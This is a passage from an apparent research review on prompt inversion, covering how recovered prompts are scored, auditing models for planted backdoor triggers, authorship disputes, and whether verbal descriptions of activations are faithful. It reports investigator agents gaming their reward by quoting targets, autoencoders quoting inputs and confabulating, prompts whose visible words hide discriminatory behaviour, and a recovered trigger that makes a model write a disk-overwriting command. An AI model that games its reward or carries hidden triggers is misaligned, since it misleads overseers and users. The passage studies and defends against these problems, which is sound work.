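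Li and Klabjan reduce this problem by using five outputs, but the maximum in their formula brings some of it back. Suppose any two outputs of the original prompt have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.4. A new output of that prompt scores 0.4 against each of the five, so it gets 0.4 overall. A candidate that quotes the first output and asks the model to repeat it scores 1 against that output and 0.4 against the other four. Its mean is 0.52 and its maximum is 1, so it gets 0.76 overall. Quoting may be rare in practice, because Li and Klabjan's candidates come from a language model that tries to guess the prompt, but the score would still reward it.

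A general weakness of functional metrics is that a prompt can score well by quoting the target output. The investigator agents described earlier learned to propose prompts that ask the model to repeat the target, because training rewarded them for making the target likely. Such a prompt can produce the output but reveals nothing that wasn't already in it. Limiting prompt length helps when the output is long. Another remedy is to require one prompt to explain several input-output pairs, as in the *BayesPO* formula, because quoting the reply to one input doesn't help with the others.

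Functional metrics also give high scores to unreadable prompts. Nando Tezoh and colleagues claim that no earlier method produces prompts that are both fluent and highly effective at eliciting the target answer, and that these two aims always conflict. They cite Lester and colleagues (2021), who studied prompts made of freely adjustable numbers instead of words. These prompts elicited the target answer with more confidence than natural prompts did, but became gibberish when converted to the nearest tokens. A high score is appropriate for such gibberish if the purpose is to trigger an output. A user who wants to adapt the prompt to a new product also needs to be able to read it, so the evaluator has to score readability separately.

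Even a perfect functional score doesn't show that a candidate was the original prompt, as the tied prompts in the Bogotá example illustrate. A poor score is more informative, because a candidate that almost never leads to anything like the observed output probably wasn't the original, provided the evaluator has the right model and settings.

### A sounder evaluation

Evaluators should first state whether they are trying to recover the original prompt or to find one that makes the model produce similar output. If they want the original, the main result should be exact match or the share of important details recovered, with the functional score used as a check that can rule out candidates. If they want a prompt that produces similar output, the functional score should be the main result and resemblance to the original secondary, and low resemblance should not count as a fault.

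It helps to report both kinds of score in either case, as Suhail and colleagues do. Their results for Reverse Prompt Engineering would look like a complete failure if they reported only prompt scores, and like a success if they reported only response cosine. They do not report a score for the original prompt against itself or for a generic prompt. Both comparisons seem worth including, given the evidence on noise floors and the Kaggle contest, where a fixed sentence scored nearly as well as trained models. A suitable generic prompt for a functional test would name only the topic of the output, such as "Write about competitors' pricing". If the recovered prompt does no better than that, the inverter has identified little more than the topic.

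The evaluator should also score prompts on outputs that the inverter has not seen, as researchers routinely do with other models. This would catch prompts that quote or overfit the observed text. If the prompt is meant for reuse, the evaluator should change the input too. Li and Klabjan ran a similar test with marketing plans, video game designs and song lyrics. They inferred a prompt from each text, changed the product or theme, and generated a new text. College students compared each new text with one from a standard template, without knowing which was which, and preferred the one from the recovered prompt in 66 of 84 judgments. The result suggests that the recovered prompts were useful, but it doesn't show that they worked as well as the originals, which were unknown.

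Since several prompts usually fit an output, it also makes sense to evaluate a set of candidates, not just the first. PTP can produce such sets, but its results tables report scores for only one prompt per response. For the historical question, the measure is coverage, the share of test cases in which the original prompt is among the candidates. Every method has to produce the same number of candidates, because a longer list is more likely to include the original.

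Calibration requires the inverter to give each candidate prompt a probability. Among candidates given 30%, about 30% should be the original prompt. The same check works for details of the prompt. If three of seven prompts sampled according to the inverter's probabilities include a request for code, the user should have asked for code in about 43% of such cases.

A single score can reward both. If $q(x \mid y)$ is the probability that the inverter gives to the original prompt $x$ after seeing the output $y$, the log loss is $-\log_2 q(x \mid y)$. Its average is lowest when the inverter reports the true posterior, and that minimum is the conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$. In the Bogotá example the minimum is 1.56 bits, so an inverter that averages 1.56 bits has done as well as possible, even though it often can't name the prompt. The theory is standard probability, but using it to score recovered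 prompts is a proposal, not established practice. Nobody knows the minimum for real prompts, but we can still compare two inverters that have the same information by their average loss.

For the functional question, no list of all working prompts exists, so nobody can compute what share of them a set of candidates contains. An auditor can instead count how many clearly different candidates pass the functional test. Ten rewordings of the same request should count as one, because they reveal only one way to trigger the output.

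## What a recovered prompt can explain about a model's output

When a chatbot writes something strange or harmful, the prompt is a natural place to look for the reason. Many hope that a prompt that reproduces the output will also explain it.

A recovered prompt that reproduces an output may not explain how the model originally produced it. To answer "What is the capital of Colombia?", a model has to recall a fact, but to follow "Reply with the single word Bogotá", it only has to copy a word. If someone typed the second prompt and an inverter returned the first, the recovered prompt would still produce "Bogotá", but it would wrongly suggest that the model had recalled the capital.

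### Sufficiency, actual cause and wording

A recovered prompt might support three different claims about an output:

- *Sufficiency*: this prompt leads the model to produce the output.
- *Actual cause*: somebody gave the model this prompt, and the output was the result.
- *Wording*: the words of the prompt show what the model responds to.

Running a recovered prompt is an easy way to check whether it is sufficient to produce the output. One run is enough with greedy decoding, while sampling requires repeated runs to estimate how often the output or something close to it appears. The prompt is still sufficient even if many other prompts produce the same output.

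Showing which prompt actually caused an output requires a log of the conversation or enough evidence to rule out the other candidates. The actual cause may be a prompt that would rarely produce that output. For example, someone who asks for a poem causes the poem they get, though the same request would almost never produce the same poem again.

Showing that a prompt's wording affected the output requires experiments that change the words. A log of the prompt isn't enough, because it doesn't show which tokens made a difference. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete most of the tokens in their original passages without changing the model's continuation.

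### Prompt Waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* how misleading the wording claim can be for continuous prompts. A continuous prompt consists directly of embeddings, the lists of numbers that normally represent tokens. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does some task well, while the model itself stays unchanged. To interpret the result, researchers often replace each list with the token whose embedding is nearest, as measured by dot product.

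The paper's hypothesis is that for any text, there is a continuous prompt that performs a task almost as well as the best one of the same length but whose nearest tokens spell out that text. To find such prompts, the researchers minimised

$$\text{task loss}(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2}{L},$$

where $p$ is the continuous prompt, $E(t)$ the embeddings of the chosen text $t$, and $L$ its length in tokens. The second term keeps the prompt close to the text, and they usually set its weight $\gamma$ to 0.01.

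They tried 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. The table gives averages in percent, with F1 measuring the overlap between the nearest words and the chosen text:

| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, reading as unrelated text | F1 with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
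| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews but read as a line of computer code. Prompts that read as a correct description of their task lost about 1.5% of their accuracy relative to unconstrained prompts, about the same as prompts that read as irrelevant text.

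Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, infinitely many continuous prompts have the same nearest tokens. For example, doubling all the numbers at one position changes what the model receives but leaves the nearest token unchanged, because every dot product doubles. Second, a deep network can turn small differences in input into large differences in output, so even the small region around one text contains prompts for many tasks. In line with this, the loss of accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Prompts of only four tokens matched the chosen text less closely, with an F1 below 60%.

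The researchers built these prompts to be misleading, so the results show that such prompts exist, but not how often an ordinary continuous prompt misleads. In some examples, a word related to the real task also appeared. A prompt for grading reviews changed "passive sheep" to "terrible sheep", and one for news topics gained the word "Category".

The result also doesn't transfer directly to text prompts. A model given a continuous prompt never receives the words nearest to it, whereas a model tested with a recovered text prompt processes exactly that text. Khashabi and colleagues still doubt that gradients alone can lead to a meaningful input for an output such as "Joe Biden", because searching over blends of tokens has the same problem as searching over continuous prompts.

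SODA, the search algorithm by Skapars and colleagues, does use such blends, but it tests actual tokens at every step, so it never accepts a blend that fails when converted to real tokens. When it recovered natural sentences, it also had access to the logits, which carry far more information than a two-word answer. The pessimism still seems justified when a search has only a short answer to match, since another gradient search found gibberish for "Roger Federer". The evil twins show that even a text prompt that works may contain words that mean little to a reader.

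The paper also describes how someone could exploit the mismatch between a continuous prompt's nearest words and its effect on the model. A company might tune such a prompt to rank job applications, and the rankings might discriminate against a minority. The company could then reassure its customers by showing them the prompt's nearest words, which look harmless. Customers would have to test the system to find the problem, for example on applications that differ only in the applicant's group.

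### Auditing for planted triggers

An auditor who suspects that someone has planted a trigger in a model can search for a prompt that produces the suspected behaviour. A successful search shows that a prompt can elicit the behaviour, which may be reason enough not to deploy the model, but it doesn't show that the auditor has found the planted trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the winning team's triggers worked almost every time but resembled the planted ones no more than random sentences did.

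If the recovered string differs from the planted trigger, a filter that blocks the recovered string will let the trigger through, and training the model to ignore the recovered string may not affect the trigger either. An investigator who wants to know who planted the trigger, or where else it appears, also needs the exact planted string.

A working trigger doesn't show that anyone planted one, since searches can also find prompts for outputs that nobody planted. As a control, an auditor could run the recovered trigger on a copy of the model from before the suspect training. If that copy also produces the behaviour, the training isn't what made this string work. The auditor could also search for prompts that produce comparable outputs nobody is likely to have planted, and see whether those outputs are just as easy to elicit.

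Skapars and colleagues recovered six triggers word for word, which shows that exact recovery is possible. Four were strings of ordinary words, such as "rep ranked fine loves focuses", and two were random-looking letters and digits. One trigger made the model write a command that overwrites a disk.

However, SODA had the output logits for these searches, and computing them requires running the model with the real trigger. An auditor might have them if the provider recorded the probabilities during an attack, but an auditor who only suspects a behaviour has just the text of that behaviour. Entrants in the challenge had the model's weights and the text of each target, but not the logits that the hidden triggers produced. SODA's success therefore doesn't show that the entrants could have found the planted strings with a better search.

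### Disputes over who wrote a text

If someone publishes a harmful text and says that a company's model wrote it, Skapars and colleagues propose to settle the dispute by searching for a prompt that produces the text. They stress that SODA had no false positives when it had access to the logits, so a perfect match very probably identifies the original prompt.

With all the logits for one output token, SODA found about 3,000 matching prompts, and every one was the original. The true error rate for such prompts is therefore probably below 0.1%. This is good evidence that a match is the original prompt, but it covers only random strings of up to three tokens and a very small model.

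A match on logits doesn't by itself show that the model generated the text. SODA compares the probabilities at each position given the preceding words. Anyone with the model's weights can append their own text to any prompt and compute these probabilities, even if the model would never have generated that text. SODA might then recover the prompt with a perfect score. The company would also have to check that the text is a likely output of the recovered prompt.

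In most disputes, only the published text is available, not the logits. With text alone, about half of SODA's matches at 10 tokens of output were wrong, meaning that the prompt produced the text but wasn't the original. At 100 tokens, none were wrong. The model had written all of the texts in this test, so the experiment doesn't show how often a search would find a prompt for a text written by a person, which could lead to the model being blamed for it.

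If the search found a prompt that leads to the text, the company would learn that its model can produce the text, but not whether it did. The accuser might have written the text and then searched for such a prompt. A prompt that includes the text and asks the model to repeat it would often work too, but it would show only that the model will copy the text when asked, which is a much weaker accusation than that the model came up with it.

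A failed search can be evidence in the company's favour, but its strength depends on how often the search finds prompts that do exist. In an example from Skapars and colleagues, SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps when it has the logits. If SODA finds nothing, they conclude "with 90% confidence" that any prompt behind the output has a different length.

That figure is the probability of finding a four-token prompt if one exists. The probability that one exists after a failed search also depends on how likely it was beforehand. A failed search lowers a probability of 50% to 9%, but lowers a probability of 90% only to 47%.

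When a search has only the output text, its failure to find a prompt is very weak evidence that no short prompt produced the text. SODA's text-only searches failed 83% of the time even with 100 tokens of output, so a failure would lower a 50% chance that a short prompt produced the text only to about 45%. Real prompts are also usually much longer, and deployed chatbots usually sample their tokens, while the text-only search assumes greedy decoding. The company's own logs are much better evidence of the prompt, if they are complete and others can trust them.

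### What inputs with the same internal state have in common

When many inputs lead to nearly the same result, comparing them can also be informative. The differences between them show what the model ignores, and the features they share suggest what it uses.

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to activations, the numbers a model computes at some point inside the network. The preimage here is the set of inputs whose activation at that point lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the one under study. A tolerance is needed because different inputs rarely produce exactly the same numbers.

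To sample from the preimage, Huang and colleagues train a second model, a decoder, to reconstruct inputs from activations. They add randomness so that the decoder proposes varied inputs, then run each one through the original model and measure the distance between its activation and the original one. This ensures that every input they keep belongs to the preimage, but the decoder may miss some kinds of input. They check for missed inputs by listing all inputs in one case and by constructing counter-examples in others.

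One case study uses a small model that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. For an input whose query letter was "g", the preimage at that letter contained only inputs with the same query letter. One layer later, at the colon, the preimage contained inputs with various query letters but the same count. By this stage the model had largely dropped the letter and kept the count, which is all it needs to answer.

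Huang and colleagues then tested this account with activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one that a slightly different input produces. The effect on the answer matched the route they had inferred. This test provides evidence about what the model uses, beyond a description of what the inputs have in common.

The method explained errors in another model, which adds three-digit numbers. The preimages showed that the model did not consistently pass a carry from the ones place to the hundreds, as 256 + 147 requires when the carry from the ones turns 9 tens into 10. According to the paper, this failure accounts for all of the model's mistakes.

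Huang and colleagues say they adjusted $\epsilon$ until they could read coherent concepts from the preimage, so a researcher could choose a value that favours the expected answer. An activation can also contain information that barely affects the distance. In the letter-counting model, inputs with three and four occurrences of "g" at first fell within the same preimage. The next component moved them apart, which it could do only if the activation already contained some information about the count. It is therefore safer to say that a feature has little effect on an activation than that the model has discarded it.

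The main case studies used small models, the largest being GPT-2 Small, though there are preliminary results for a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

### Are text descriptions of activations faithful?

More recent methods have a language model describe an activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents one such method from Anthropic. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. Another, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the real activation.

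This reward resembles a functional metric for prompts and has similar weaknesses. A description can score well by quoting the input, just as a prompt can score well by quoting the output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that receives several neighbouring activations and whose descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. The last 12 tokens of the input alone were enough to reconstruct 64% of the variance in the activations, while the full method reached about 80%.

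Descriptions can also score well while containing many false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders released by Anthropic. The input text did not support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Even so, a language model given only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example from the researchers' own reruns, the input gave a singer's real name, and the description contained three different names, all wrong. The description usefully conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name, but it would mislead a reader who believed the details.

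A claim that the input doesn't support may still be true of the model's computation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, and calls such descriptions implausible rather than false for this reason. The figures from Lek and colleagues therefore measure how often the descriptions misstate the text, not how often they misstate the model's computation.

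*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor can distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor ranked the description of the right activation above descriptions of unrelated ones in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher in only 60.2% of 35 cases, which is not clearly better than guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points.

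The test covers one released model and assumes that the unedited descriptions are true. Many of those descriptions probably already contained false claims, given the findings of Lek and colleagues. The result still suggests that the training reward does little to discourage an additional false claim.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that prompt inversion makes it hard to evaluate activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. If an oracle can recover the input from the activation, it can answer questions about the input without revealing anything about the model under study.

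In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods for verbalizing activations on questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method answered 64% correctly, the same as a baseline that saw only the input text. With a second model, the baseline did better, at 68% against 61%.

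They then trained a model on facts about invented people and tried to read those facts from its activations with the two methods. Both scored zero. In the opposite experiment, the describing model had learned the facts and the model under study had not. The methods gave the "right" answer in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since there were at most ten possible answers, but a faithful description should not have contained the facts. The describing model seems to have supplied them from its own training.

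### Choosing between rival explanations

Rival explanations don't by themselves discredit a recovered prompt, since other explanations have rivals too. But an investigator has to find tests on which the rivals would give different results, and reproducing the original output is not such a test, because all the candidate prompts pass it.

Changing one element of a recovered prompt at a time can show which elements affect the output. If replacing "Colombia" with "Peru" changes the answer from "Bogotá" to "Lima", the model responds to the name of the country. If replacing other words with synonyms has no effect, that suggests the exact phrasing matters little. These results are good evidence about the recovered prompt. They apply to the original only if it contained the same element and the model used it in the same way, so it is better to test the original when it is available.

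An investigator can also use a recovered prompt to predict new outputs. Suppose a chatbot gives a one-word reply. Its system prompt may demand brevity, or the user may have asked for one word. The investigator can ask the same chatbot a question without requesting a short answer, and a long reply would be strong evidence against the system prompt explanation. Asking for another one-word answer would not help, because the test only works if the two explanations predict different replies.

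Lek and colleagues use the same principle to test descriptions of activations. A language model sees only the description and has to answer a question whose answer would be different for a closely related text. For instance, a description that mentions only the loan of a book can't distinguish "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability of the correct answer given the right description with its probability given the related text's description. During training, the average log ratio of the two rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 nats to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats, and the later values correspond to a factor of roughly 3 to 11. The descriptions became more specific even as the share of unsupported claims grew.

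A detail that appears in every candidate prompt is more credible than one that appears only once. But candidates from one inverter share its prior and may agree for that reason alone, so agreement between inverters with different training data is better evidence. The same is true of activation descriptions. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their descriptions were not equally plausible.

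Comparing possible answers directly helps when an investigator can list them in advance. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four activation oracles to identify a secret word that a model had learned but did not reveal in its outputs. For every oracle, scoring each word on a list was more accurate than the other methods tested, and the scores were the best guide to which answers were correct. The equivalent for prompts is to apply Bayes' rule to a list of candidates. Neither method can find an answer missing from its list.

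No single test establishes that an explanation is faithful to what the model did. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures that may capture different things and lead to different conclusions. An explanation that passes several unrelated tests therefore deserves more trust than one that does very well on a single measure.
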